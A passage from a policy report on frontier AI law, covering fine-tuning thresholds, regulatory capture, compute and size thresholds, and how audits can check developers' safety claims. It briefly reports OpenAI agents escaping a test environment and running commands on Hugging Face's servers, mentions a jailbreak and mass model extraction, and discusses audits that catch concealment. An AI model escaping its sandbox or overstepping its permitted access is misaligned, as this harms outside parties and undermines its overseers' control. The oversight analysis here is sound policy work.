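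A small developer may not have the servers to run a controlled service, so the law should let a cloud company or public body run that stage. The law should also give the regulator a deadline, because an open-ended delay would be another hidden ban.

### Fine-tuning and the one-third test

Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes a "provider", with a developer's duties, only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, that threshold is 10^25.

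The threshold is relative because training a large model on a given amount of new data takes more compute than training a small one. If the modifier doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold becomes a third of 10^25 for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* lists these fallback amounts beside the general test. In the example above, the fallback would be about 3.3 × 10^24, so a developer that kept its compute figure secret would lower the modifier's threshold by two-thirds.

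A company that modifies an ordinary model has duties only for its own changes and the data it added, while one that modifies a model with systemic risk takes on the full set of duties, including notifying the Commission. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers will become providers only in exceptional circumstances, and according to the guidelines, few modifications met the test for becoming one in 2025.

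The one-third test spares thousands of businesses that adapt models for ordinary purposes, but it is a poor guide to danger. Removing a model's refusals can take very little compute, and post-training can add a lot of ability. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as saying that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training". If an outside company had made the same gains with a quarter of the original compute, it would not have become a provider under the test.

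The one-third test also leaves a gap near the EU's main threshold of 10^25 operations. Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 × 10^24 operations and another company modifies it using 2.5 × 10^24 more. The Commission counts the compute behind weights that a new model builds on, so the modified model's total is 1.05 × 10^25, and it is presumed to pose systemic risk. But the modifier added only 31% of the original compute, so it doesn't count as a provider, and the original developer's model is still below the threshold. On the compute tests alone, nobody has to notify the Commission. Officials could still rely on the broader standard of a significant change, which is a good reason to write that standard into the statute and treat the one-third figure as a guide.

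A capability law could require a modifier to run a short test if it removed safeguards, trained the model on material closely related to a listed danger, or had other reason to think a listed ability had improved. A company that fine-tuned a model on its own contracts would not have to run the test. If the modifier works through the original developer's service and never holds the weights, the developer should keep the duty to test, because it can screen the training data and test the result.

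### Distilled models

A company that distils a model trains a new one, so it is the developer of the new model and should test it. Rules based on training compute often don't cover distilled models. The European Commission counts the compute used to generate private training data, including answers the company discards, but not the compute used to train the larger model being distilled.

The original developer can't test a copy it doesn't have, but it may be able to detect the copying. According to Stout, Anthropic disclosed that three Chinese laboratories had collected more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so the company would have had to connect the accounts to notice the scale. Stout argues that a company selling access can often prevent misuse more cheaply than anyone else. The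 law could require large sellers to look for linked accounts and report mass extraction, but it shouldn't hold them liable for the copy's later behaviour, which they can't control.

### Abilities added by tools or extra computing

A business can make a model more capable without retraining it by giving it better tools or letting it make many attempts. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that an ability requiring 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass may require only 10^24 in a model that can use more computing on each problem.

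The company that built the product is best placed to test it, because the model's developer may never see the customer's software. But it would be wasteful for every business with a chatbot to repeat tests for biological weapons. The developer could publish the harness and computing limits that its testers used, and a business that stayed within those limits could rely on the developer's results. A business that went far beyond them, or built a product for a listed dangerous field such as hacking, would arrange a new test.

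Businesses that run models for customers can also log requests, limit computing and suspend accounts. Ansari assessed twenty similar controls and found that commercial technology already existed for fifteen. Those fifteen are ready only if the operator cooperates and users have low to medium capability, and none of the twenty was adequate against a highly capable state. Checking individual requests also intrudes on privacy much more than checking who rents a large cluster for training.

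### Models used only inside a company

The developer of an internal model is the only party that can test or fix it, so the law doesn't need to divide the duty. But no customer or host is there to notice a problem, and an internal model can still harm outsiders. Stout recounts that OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal evaluation and ran commands on Hugging Face's servers.

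The European Commission counts internal use of a model as placing it on the market if the use is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights in the EU. An internal model that decides customers' loan applications would probably count. It is less clear whether a model that only writes code for its successor would count. Requiring the full test before wide internal use, as proposed earlier, avoids this uncertainty as long as research counts as use. The regulator may not know that an internal model exists, so the law could let the regulator ask cloud providers about very large training runs and could protect employees who report undisclosed models.

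### Developers abroad

EU duties apply wherever the developer is based. A foreign developer must appoint a representative in the EU before putting its model on the market there. If the developer clearly excludes the EU instead, a business that builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU becomes the provider, so the European Commission still has someone to hold responsible.

This arrangement is weaker when developers release weights freely. Developers of open-source models don't need a representative unless the model has systemic risk, and even then a laboratory with no European office or revenue might ignore the duty. Some open-weight models don't qualify for this exemption, regardless of risk. The Commission's conditions disqualify a licence that requires separate commercial licences for specific uses, and TechInformed reports that Kimi K3's licence requires certain hosting businesses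 to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot.

American trade law does little to restrict models that anyone can download for free. Stout explains that putting a foreign company on the Entity List restricts exports to that company but doesn't stop Americans from downloading its model. Freely published software generally falls outside export controls, and the main emergency sanctions statute exempts informational materials. He expects restrictions on services and transactions to hold up better in court.

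That makes local hosts the most practical target, but the law should distinguish between two kinds. A repository stores files that others upload. It can delete a file but cannot recall copies, and the Commission treats the uploader, not the repository, as the provider. A business that runs the model for customers can see their requests and switch the model off. The law could require a repository to remove weights after an official order, and could also require a business running the model to monitor for misuse.

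Hosts shouldn't have to prove that every foreign model is safe. If they did, they would probably drop models from unfamiliar developers, which would protect established domestic companies. A government laboratory can test the models instead. CAISI finished assessing GLM-5.2 about three weeks after its release, and didn't need the developer to have an American office. The threshold should be the same for foreign and domestic models, and for open and closed ones. According to The Next Web, the White House's voluntary framework doesn't yet cover open models.

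### Dividing the duties

Putting every duty on the original developer is simple, and it works well before release because one test can serve thousands of later users. After an open release, the developer would have to answer for changes it can't see or undo, and many developers would stop publishing weights. Making modifiers responsible solves that problem, but some are anonymous or can't afford a test. Hosts are easier to find, but they can't retrain the model, and users can switch to another host.

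Sharing the duties is the best option if each one has a named owner. Otherwise every company in the chain can assume that another has done the test. A clause might read:

> The developer shall test a covered model before substantial internal use and again before release. Anyone who materially increases a listed ability, or removes a safeguard against it, has the developer's duties for the changed model. A business that runs a covered model for others shall monitor for misuse and suspend access when the regulator orders it.

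The original developer should remain responsible for anything it concealed or failed to test before release. It should also have to tell modifiers and hosts how much compute it used to train the model, and share its test results and the weaknesses it knows of, because a small company can't judge whether it has made a model more dangerous without knowing how dangerous the original was.

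## Checking whether a rule protects incumbents

A legislature that assigns a duty also decides who pays for it. The senators and witnesses who worried about a regulatory moat in 2023 were thinking of these costs, but they offered no way to tell a rule that protects established firms from one that is merely expensive. Economists have studied this problem in other industries, and drafters can use their work to check a bill.

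### How a rule becomes a moat

The most familiar way a rule protects incumbents is by imposing a fixed cost. Testing a model for hacking ability takes about as much work whether the model has a thousand customers or a hundred million, so a large developer can spread the cost over far more sales.

Waiting for approval can cost a developer more than the test itself. Suppose a start-up spends $3 million a month on salaries and rented chips and has only one model to sell. A four-month wait costs it $12 million before its first sale. A large developer also loses money by waiting, but it can go on selling last year's model. If the law exempts models already on the market, the wait also gives that older model four more months without a new competitor.

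The cost of official discretion is harder to estimate. If an official can refuse any model that isn't "adequately safe", and the law doesn't define that phrase, developers have to guess what will pass. A July 2026 Axios column, *Behind the Curtain*, noted that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complex certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers would find it much harder. Investors may also demand better terms from a company whose only product might never be approved.

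Established firms may also write the tests. Hassabis's proposed standards body would at first develop its tests with the leading companies. This makes sense because they know the most about the models, but people tend to design tests around the way they already work. For example, a test might assume that the developer can log every conversation, which would rule out open-weight models.

Finally, a law can impose all its duties at a single threshold. A growing company would then go from no duties to the full set at once, so it may prefer to stop growing before it reaches the threshold.

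In 1971 the economist George Stigler gave the classic account of regulatory capture, arguing that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Keeping out a competitor may be worth millions to each established firm but cost each customer only a few dollars, so the firms lobby and the customers hardly notice. Stigler's account helps predict who will push for a rule, but not whether the rule would also prevent a disaster.

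Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained in 1983 how a firm can profit from something that raises its own costs, as long as it raises its rivals' costs more. For example, a rule might cost two AI companies $5 million a year each. If the newcomer sells 5 million monthly subscriptions a year, the rule adds $1 to the cost of each. If the established company sells 500 million, the rule adds one cent. When the newcomer has to raise its price by $1, the established company can probably raise its own by 10 cents without losing customers. That would bring in an extra $50 million a year, leaving the company $45 million better off after paying for the rule, even if its executives sincerely complained about the cost.

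### How firms behave near a threshold

In France, a firm that reaches 50 employees must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of its payroll, form a health and safety committee and start a profit-sharing plan, among other duties. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, studied the effects using tax records for all French firms from 1995 to 2007. Many manufacturers had 49 employees and far fewer had 50. About 12% of firms with 49 employees stayed at that size for two years in a row, compared with 4% of those with 47 and 2% of those with 52.

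The number of firms normally falls in a regular pattern as size increases. Garicano and colleagues measured how far French firms departed from that pattern and calculated what cost would explain it. Their main estimate was that the duties acted like a 2.3% tax on labour, and that crossing the 50-employee threshold was worthwhile only for a firm that would grow to about 59 workers. The tax estimate depends on how quickly returns are assumed to fall as a firm grows, and other assumed rates gave estimates from 0.7% to 5.9%. Gourio and Roys (2012), in *Size-Dependent Regulations, Firm Size Distribution, and Reallocation*, instead modelled the same threshold as a one-off cost of reaching 50 employees followed by a payroll tax. It is therefore easier to establish that firms avoid the threshold than to establish the exact form of the cost.

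Small firms gained because they avoided the duties and benefited from lower wages. Workers lost the most. Large firms lost too, so the threshold did not shield them from competition.

AI developers near a threshold will probably act as the French firms did and keep whatever number the law counts below it, but the firms that benefit may be different. The French duties cost more with each extra worker, so large firms paid roughly in proportion to their size. Much of the cost of testing an AI model is fixed, so it would be a small expense for the largest developers, while a smaller firm might limit its growth to avoid it and never become their competitor.

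American securities law has similar thresholds based on public float, the market value of the shares that outsiders hold. *Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (Ewens, Xiao and Xu, 2022) found that unusually many companies stayed just below several of them. According to Columbia Business School, the researchers compared company sizes before and after each rule, so a cluster that appeared only afterwards suggests avoidance. The paper estimates the total cost of the disclosure and governance rules at 4.1% of the median firm's market value.

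One of these thresholds is a float of $75 million. Above it, important parts of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 apply, including a requirement for an outside auditor to examine a company's financial controls. Dharmapala (2016) studied this threshold using company filings from 1993 to 2015, in a working paper that became *Estimating Firms’ Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach*. He considered whether insiders were keeping their companies small to keep their private benefits of control, and concluded that this did not explain the clustering.

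This is the closest parallel to a law requiring AI audits, because the companies were partly avoiding an outside auditor. But Ewens and colleagues also found that regulatory costs explained only a small part of the fall in the number of American public companies. Audit rules for AI could likewise be costly without being the main reason the industry has so few firms. The price of the chips needed for a frontier model may matter much more.

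A regulator couldn't repeat these studies for frontier AI, because they need thousands of firms and the frontier has only a handful. The regulator would have to look at individual cases, such as a developer whose training runs keep ending just below 10^26 operations.

### Exit and entry under the GDPR

A capability trigger would cover small firms as well as large ones, so evidence from a law with few exemptions is also useful. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, limits how companies use personal data and applies to any firm that handles Europeans' data. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the law took effect, and the number of new apps per quarter fell by 47.2%.

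The apps that disappeared had only about 3.3% of all usage, so their loss may not have mattered much to most people. The drop in new apps probably mattered more. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%, almost as much as the total number of new apps, which suggests that many of the apps nobody launched would have been popular. The number of new apps had begun to fall before the law took effect, as developers anticipated it.

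It is harder to show that the GDPR caused all of this. Janßen and colleagues had no comparison group, because the law affected developers worldwide. In the following year, 42.1% of apps from EU developers disappeared, but the share was also between 37.7% and 50% for developers in six distant countries, including Japan and India. Either the law had much the same effect everywhere or something else contributed. There are still good reasons to think the law was a major cause. The number of new apps also fell sharply in Apple's store. Within a quarter, 29.7% of apps that asked for sensitive permissions disappeared, compared with 15.6% of those that didn't. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs.

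Janßen and colleagues also estimated that the loss of new apps would eventually reduce the benefit to consumers by about 32%. The estimate comes from a model in which developers can't tell in advance which apps will succeed, and it leaves out the value of the added privacy.

App developers are only loosely comparable to frontier AI developers. A person can write an app alone at home, so a modest legal bill may be enough to stop the project. A company that has already raised $200 million to train a model is unlikely to give up because testing costs $5 million. The results are more relevant to small companies that fine-tune or distil models cheaply. If a capability law made each of them run a full set of tests, many might abandon their products, including some that would have succeeded.

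### When customers do the excluding

A rule can also help large firms by making their customers more cautious. Most websites rely on outside companies, or vendors, to show adverts, count visitors and host videos. *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) recorded which vendors more than 27,000 websites used during 2018. One week after enforcement of the GDPR began, the websites' use of vendors had fallen by 15%. Websites were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, so concentration among vendors rose by 17%, which mostly benefited Google and Facebook.

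The increase didn't depend on whether a site asked visitors for consent, which suggests that website owners, not visitors, made the choice. An owner worried about a fine may feel safer with a well-known supplier.

The overall increase in concentration had disappeared by the end of the year, but concentration was still 6.3% higher among advertising vendors, the category that regulators examined most closely. European authorities had issued no fines in this industry by then, so the results can't show whether stricter enforcement would have made the increase last. Johnson and colleagues also didn't observe prices, so they couldn't tell whether the larger vendors used their position to charge more.

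This could easily happen in AI. A bank that might share the blame for a model's failure will probably choose a supplier its lawyers already know. Stout reports that Dean Ball expects the American government to create a vague "regulatory risk" around Chinese models without banning them. If businesses responded as the websites did, that risk alone might drive many of them to established American suppliers.

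A rule that exempts small developers may still protect incumbents, because customers may prefer a supplier that the law covers. Recognised tests could help an unknown company prove that its model is safe, as long as it can get tested quickly and affordably.

### A $5 million cost at different sizes

Suppose a developer with a covered model must spend $5 million a year on testing, reports and audits. That is 10% of revenue for a company with $50 million, 1% for one with $500 million, and less than 0.01% for one with $70 billion.

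The $5 million is an assumption, and some parts of the real cost are much smaller, such as the tens of thousands of dollars ARC Prize spent on a single run of GPT-6 Astra. Specialist staff, security for the model weights and release delays are likely to cost far more than running the tests. A legislature should ask for an estimate of each cost, and of how much of the total a careful developer would spend anyway. The leading companies already test their models and write safety policies, so a rule requiring both may add very little to their costs, while a newcomer may have to pay the full amount.

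There are three common ways to treat smaller companies. A cliff exempts every company below a threshold, in this example $500 million in revenue. A phase-in increases the duties with size, and here their cost rises steadily from nothing at $50 million in revenue to $5 million at $500 million. A subsidy leaves every covered developer with the full duties but caps what it pays for them at 1% of its revenue, and the public pays the rest.

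| Yearly revenue | Full cost as a share of revenue | Company pays under a cliff | Under a phase-in | Under a subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 10% | Nothing | Nothing | $0.5 million |
| $275 million | 1.8% | Nothing | $2.5 million | $2.75 million |
| $499 million | 1% | Nothing | $4.99 million | $4.99 million |
| $500 million | 1% | $5 million | $5 million | $5 million |
| $70 billion | Under 0.01% | $5 million | $5 million | $5 million |

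The cliff gives a company a reason to stay just below $500 million in revenue. If it keeps 20% of its revenue as profit, it makes about $100 million there and would have to grow by 5%, to $525 million, to make as much after paying for compliance. That is a small obstacle for a company whose revenue is doubling every year. With the threshold at $50 million, the company would have to grow by 50%, to $75 million, before crossing it paid off. A cliff therefore does much more damage when legislators set it low, although a low threshold exempts fewer developers.

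The phase-in removes the jump in compliance costs. Each extra million dollars of revenue adds only about $11,000 to them, so companies have no reason to stay below a particular size. But some duties are hard to scale down. A company can write a shorter report or file it less often, but doing only half of a test for biological weapons may be useless.

The subsidy would cost companies about the same as the phase-in without weakening the test. Subsidising twenty companies with $50 million in revenue each would take $90 million a year in public money. Raising all of that from a single company with $70 billion in revenue would take about 0.13% of its revenue. The subsidy would need a rule counting affiliates together, so that a large company couldn't set up a small one to claim it. It wouldn't reduce delay, which needs a deadline.

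For a rule triggered by capability, the best combination is probably to phase in the paperwork and subsidize the tests. A small company with a dangerous model would still have to test it, whereas a revenue cutoff would exempt that company.

### The dispute over capture in 2025 and 2026

The argument about motives intensified in October 2025, when David Sacks, who advised President Trump on AI, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture by spreading fear. He also blamed it for state laws that he thought were hurting start-ups. Anthropic, which had supported SB 53, replied that the law spared smaller companies.

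By July 2026 the heads of all three leading American developers wanted regulation. Axios reported that Hassabis, Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei had each published a proposal in the previous five weeks that supported independent tests before release. Amodei wanted a federal agency with the power, from the start, to block a model, while Hassabis preferred an industry-funded body under federal oversight. Altman proposed an international forum, led by the United States, that would certify countries and companies and make them comply by controlling their access to frontier models and markets.

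Each plan gives somebody the power to keep a competitor out. Under Altman's, a company without a certificate might lose both its customers and the models its own products depend on. Hassabis's plan also includes industry funding, and a body that relies on a few companies for money may hesitate to offend them.

Critics of open models can also have mixed interests. Stout argues that banning open-weight models while tolerating poor security at the leading companies would protect those companies from the consequences of their failures. If a rival copies a model through thousands of fake accounts, a ban on the copy gives the original developer less reason to improve its defences.

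Most current laws spare small firms, which gives supporters of regulation a good reply to the simplest version of the capture charge. A company just above the $500 million revenue threshold in California and New York would pay about 1% of its revenue even if the heavier duties cost $5 million, and smaller companies would pay much less because their duties are lighter. Such a law seems unlikely to keep start-ups out through its direct costs. This reply doesn't apply to a law with a capability trigger and no size exemption, so such a law needs a subsidy.

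Some incumbents have also fought these laws, as OpenAI did with SB 1047. This is weaker evidence that the laws don't protect incumbents, because Salop and Scheffman's argument implies that a company might profit from a rule it dislikes.

A third reply is that having no rule can distort competition too. If tests are optional, a developer that skips them saves money and reaches customers before more careful rivals. Governments may also intervene without a settled procedure when something alarms them. Axios reported that American officials privately admitted that leaving AI alone was untenable, after concerns about hacking had twice pushed them to improvise regulation that summer.

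### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

In the first of those interventions, on June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered a single company, Anthropic, to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) report in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry* that officials cited a possible jailbreak, a way of getting round the safeguards against hacking. They describe the order as the first use of export controls on an AI model instead of on chips. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality in real time, so it withdrew the models from everyone. The government later reversed the order.

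The order named Anthropic, one of the leading incumbents, and made it easier for rivals to compete with it. The next day Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and promised access without borders, and the Japanese developer Sakana advertised a model as free from the risk of export controls. Graylin and Rosenwasser treat these announcements as responses to the order. That may be true of the marketing, but Z.ai can't have trained GLM-5.2 overnight. They also report that Chinese open-weight models' share of usage on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models, had risen from under 2% in late 2024 to a majority in 2026. The shift to these models was therefore probably well under way before June.

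A useful check is whether the government would have given the same order to a competitor whose model had the same weakness. The administration soon restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.6 as well, which makes simple favouritism less likely, but nobody outside the government could check whether it had applied the same standard. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal legislation from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), says the administration regularly prevents releases "based on unspecified criteria".

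The order also didn't closely match the reported danger. An American criminal could use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign one, and Graylin and Rosenwasser point out that a ban on foreign nationals would lock many of a lab's own engineers out of its models. An order to fix the weakness and retest the models would have addressed the danger more directly.

Officials may sometimes need to act against one developer before they can write a general rule. ARI would let them issue an emergency order that took effect immediately but lapsed after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of severe harm that was present or imminent. Under those rules, the order of June 12 would have expired on June 15 unless officials had defended it before a judge. An emergency order should also name the dangerous ability and the evidence for it, so that the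 government can hold the next developer to the same standard.

### A checklist for drafts

The checks below apply to a draft rule's effects, so nobody has to prove what its supporters intended. Each warning sign may be justified, so the drafter should ask for the justification in writing.

| What to check | Warning sign | What might justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Link to a danger | Nobody can say which harm a duty prevents | The duty is light and helps officials learn about new risks |
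| Equal treatment | Two equally capable models have different duties | One developer has concealed something or has weaker security |
| Cost | A cheaper procedure would give the same evidence | Officials tried the cheaper procedure and it missed dangerous models |
| Delay | The regulator has no deadline, or older models stay on sale untested | A short hold while testers examine a grave danger |
| Thresholds | Every duty begins at once, at a small size | The duty is worthless unless a company carries it out in full |
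| Test writers | Leading developers write or approve the tests | No good reason, though they can supply evidence |
| Ways to comply | Only companies that keep their weights private can comply | The model has a named ability that is too dangerous to release |
| Discretion | Officials publish no criteria or reasons, and there is no appeal | Secrecy about test questions, if a judge can see them |
| Duplication | A developer must repeat the same test for several governments | The tests cover different dangers |
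| Review | Duties can grow but never shrink | The danger has grown too |

The quickest check is whether the rule treats developers equally. A drafter can replace the largest developer with a small one, a foreign one and one that publishes its weights, keeping the model's abilities the same. If a duty changes, the drafter should be able to explain why in terms of safety. The laws in California and New York fail this check by favouring small companies, which is more a gap in safety than a protection for incumbents.

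ARI's blueprint does well on several points. The regulator would write the standards, and developers would only contribute to them. A developer that meets the federal rules wouldn't also have to satisfy a state rule on the same conduct, unless the state rule was more protective. The scheme would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

Under one of ARI's provisions, if a developer demonstrates stronger safety measures, the government can raise the minimum for everyone at the next review. This could spread good practice, but it could also let a rich company raise its rivals' costs. The company could adopt a $50 million security system, show that it works and wait for the regulator to require it. ARI does allow technical standards to relax if the public remains as safe as before. A drafter could also require the regulator to set the required result, accept any method that achieves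 it, and show that each increase reduces a named danger enough to justify the cost to the smallest covered developer.

The regulator should record who enters and leaves the market from the day a law passes, because the number of new apps began to fall before the GDPR took effect. Counting the companies that close wouldn't be enough, since the larger loss from the GDPR was in apps that nobody launched. Each year, the regulator could ask investors and cloud providers which projects developers had dropped, and whether the reason was the cost of the rules, the price of chips or a test showing that the model was dangerous. If many developers blamed a duty that hadn't helped to find any dangerous models, the regulator would have good reason to look for a cheaper alternative.

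## Designing an audit that can verify safety claims

A duty that treats every developer fairly can still achieve little if nobody can tell whether developers have carried it out. For a duty to be auditable, the developer must state a claim in advance and keep evidence for it. The law must set a standard for judging that evidence, and the auditor must have access to the evidence.

"Take reasonable care against misuse" fails on all of these. A court can apply such a phrase after an accident, when both sides are arguing about a known harm. An auditor on a yearly visit has no accident to start from, and two honest auditors could reach opposite conclusions about the same company. A drafter could replace the phrase with statements like these (the figures are invented):

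| Statement | Evidence the developer keeps | Auditor's check |
|---|---|---|
| Before testing, the developer lists the kinds of misuse it is guarding against | A dated and signed list | Compare the date with those of the tests and the release |
| Outside testers get past the safeguards in no more than 5% of attempts | Every attempt, with the model version and settings | Rerun a sample on the version customers use |
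| Staff review every account that the monitoring system flags within 24 hours | The time of each flag and each review | Draw accounts at random, and send in requests that ought to raise a flag |
| A named officer approves the release and any exceptions | The decision and the reasons for it | Interview the officer and anyone who disagreed |

If the auditor draws 100 flagged accounts at random and finds that staff reviewed all of them on time, the auditor can be about 95% confident that fewer than 3% of all flagged accounts were reviewed late. But this check covers only flagged accounts, and a monitoring system that hardly ever flags anyone could still pass it. The auditor therefore also has to send in test requests to see whether the system flags them.

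A checkable statement can still be too weak. If the company chose the 5% figure itself, an auditor can confirm that the company met the target without knowing whether 5% is safe.

### Compliance, adequacy and capability

ARI's blueprint separates compliance assurance, which checks whether a developer follows its published safety framework, from adequacy assurance, which checks whether the framework meets the government's minimum standards. A capability audit instead measures what the model can do.

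| Audit | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | The company kept its promises in the areas the auditor examined | Whether the promises were strong enough |
| Adequacy | A company that follows this framework would meet the standard | Whether anyone follows it |
| Capability | Testers could not get the model to do a listed dangerous thing | Whether better testers could, and whether the company is well run |

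A company that keeps a promise to test for hacking ability once a year on ten easy tasks passes a compliance audit but should fail an adequacy audit. A company with an excellent framework that skips a test before a rushed release should pass the adequacy audit but fail the compliance audit. ARI points out that testing models and examining practices also catch different failures. Testing can reveal that a model crossed a threshold and the developer did nothing, while examining practices can reveal that the developer never ran its tests.

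ARI would eventually let accredited private auditors share the compliance work, which is the technical job of checking a company against a published text, but would always leave judgements of adequacy to the government. This division is sensible because judging adequacy means making a policy decision about how much risk the public should accept, and a private auditor who made that decision would in effect be writing the law.

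Under a capability trigger, the capability audit comes first because it helps decide which duties apply. The other two audits cover what the developer does to meet those duties.

### Four levels of assurance

Any of these audits can be shallow or deep. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how far readers can rely on a finding. The costs are their own estimates and are very uncertain.

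| Level | Scope and duration | Access | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | One system, for a few weeks to a few months | The model's answers and written reasoning, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | One or more systems and wider company practices, for months at least | Some of the model's internals, samples of training and test logs, computing records, interviews across departments | $1 million or more |
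| AAL-3, high | The whole company, over several years | Everything inside every model, and authority to examine any system or decision | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | The whole company, continuously | The same, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, the auditor largely takes the company's word for anything outside the tests. A typical finding would be that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. The auditor could easily miss an ability that takes unusual skill to bring out, or a second model that the company didn't mention. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first audits of this kind.

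An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on direct evidence, rerunning a sample of the company's tests and confirming that the model being audited is the one customers use. The auditor also verifies most of the company's safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. These checks can expose sloppy work and cherry-picked results, but the auditor still assumes that the sampled areas are typical and that the company isn't trying to deceive anyone.

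AAL-3 removes the need for most of that trust. Auditors watch major training runs and releases as they happen and account for the company's use of its chips, so a large secret training run would leave some chip use unexplained. They would catch most concealment but might miss it if the company had tampered with the monitoring itself.

AAL-4 is for parties who expect cheating, such as two governments checking each other's compliance with an AI treaty. Several independently selected teams would inspect the company, and some would destroy sample chips to look for tampering. The teams might still miss a completely new method of cheating.

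In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 was very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. They recommended that every frontier developer have at least an AAL-1 audit, and that the leading companies soon move up to AAL-2. A legislature can therefore require checks that expose carelessness, but it can't yet count on an audit to expose determined fraud. It should also specify the level of audit, because if a law just requires "an audit", many companies will buy the cheapest one that qualifies.

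### What the auditor sees, and the security risk

The safest way to give auditors access to a model is to let them send it questions, because the weights stay on the company's servers. To find the worst a model could do, auditors also need a version without its safeguards, and sometimes permission to fine-tune it or examine its internal workings. The weights are the most dangerous part to expose, since a thief could run a stolen copy without safeguards. A secure testing environment lets auditors work on a model without taking a copy, and can stop the company from watching the tests and training on the questions. Anthropic and AISI have tried one that uses protected areas of Nvidia chips, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

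Internal records, such as incident reports and decision logs, contain trade secrets, and an auditor who works for several developers might carry ideas from one to another. Companies planning a merger handle a similar problem with "clean teams", who can see the other side's secrets but take no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. An auditor could read sensitive files on site or on a monitored laptop. If those limits also stop her from taking notes, she can't show later how she reached her conclusion. She could instead leave her notes at the company in a sealed store that only she and the regulator could open.

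Interviews with staff put fewer files at risk, and they are the best way to learn whether people follow the written rules. An employee may still reveal a secret by accident, so auditors need a duty of confidentiality. Managers shouldn't sit in on the interviews, because employees may fear for their jobs.

Unreleased systems are the most sensitive, since a leak would tell competitors what a company plans to do. An audit is also most likely to miss something in these systems. Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor can be right about a company's main product and still miss a riskier research model, or an internal tool with wider permissions. An auditor could start with a list of every model the company runs, who uses it and what it can access, then choose which to examine. Comparing the list with the company's computing records would help show whether it is complete.

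Auditors pose a security risk, but frontier developers already face one. Thieves have stolen research secrets from at least two of them, according to Brundage and colleagues. The auditor should also examine the company's security, and prove that the auditor's own security is at least as good.

### The audit duty in Illinois and the evidence duties in California

Illinois's SB 315 passed the state senate 52 to 5 and the house 110 to 0 in May 2026, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The law takes effect at the start of 2027, but large developers don't need a framework until January 1, 2028. Their yearly audits begin on that date or 90 days after they first qualify as large, whichever is later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

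The Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, gives the auditor access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer can require the auditor to work on site and can restrict copying and note-taking. The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations, assess the developer's internal controls in detail, and set out the methods and information used. The lead auditor must sign it.

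This is mainly a compliance audit. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer sets capability thresholds and protects unreleased weights, but the auditor doesn't have to judge whether those thresholds are sensible. The bill doesn't mention any right to test the model or specify a level of assurance.

Law firms describe the audit's scope differently. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* both describe the audit as if it covered the whole Act. DLA Piper (2026) limits it to the section on frontier AI frameworks, which is closer to the bill's wording, "the requirements of this Section". The duty to report serious incidents within 72 hours is in another section, so an auditor might never check whether the developer met that deadline. A drafter who copies the clause should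 replace "this Section" with "this Act".

California's SB 53 requires much of the same evidence but no audit. Besides the frameworks, risk summaries and incident reports described earlier, large developers must disclose how much outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments. A developer that redacts a published document must keep the full version for five years. Under this approach, as Singer and colleagues' *Trust but Verify* describes it, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims.

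California currently relies more on trust than on verification, because nobody has to examine developers' records regularly. The evidence duties are still useful because they oblige companies to make claims that someone can check later. Cooley (2026) sees Illinois's law as a possible next phase, in which outsiders verify what companies disclose. California could reach that phase by adding an audit clause and an explicit duty to keep test logs, without rewriting the rest of its law.

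### What outsiders learned inside OpenAI

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face led to the most revealing outside look at a developer's internal records so far. OpenAI had given its agents tasks from ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark. After the attack, two METR staff members and one researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) includes the opening of their report.

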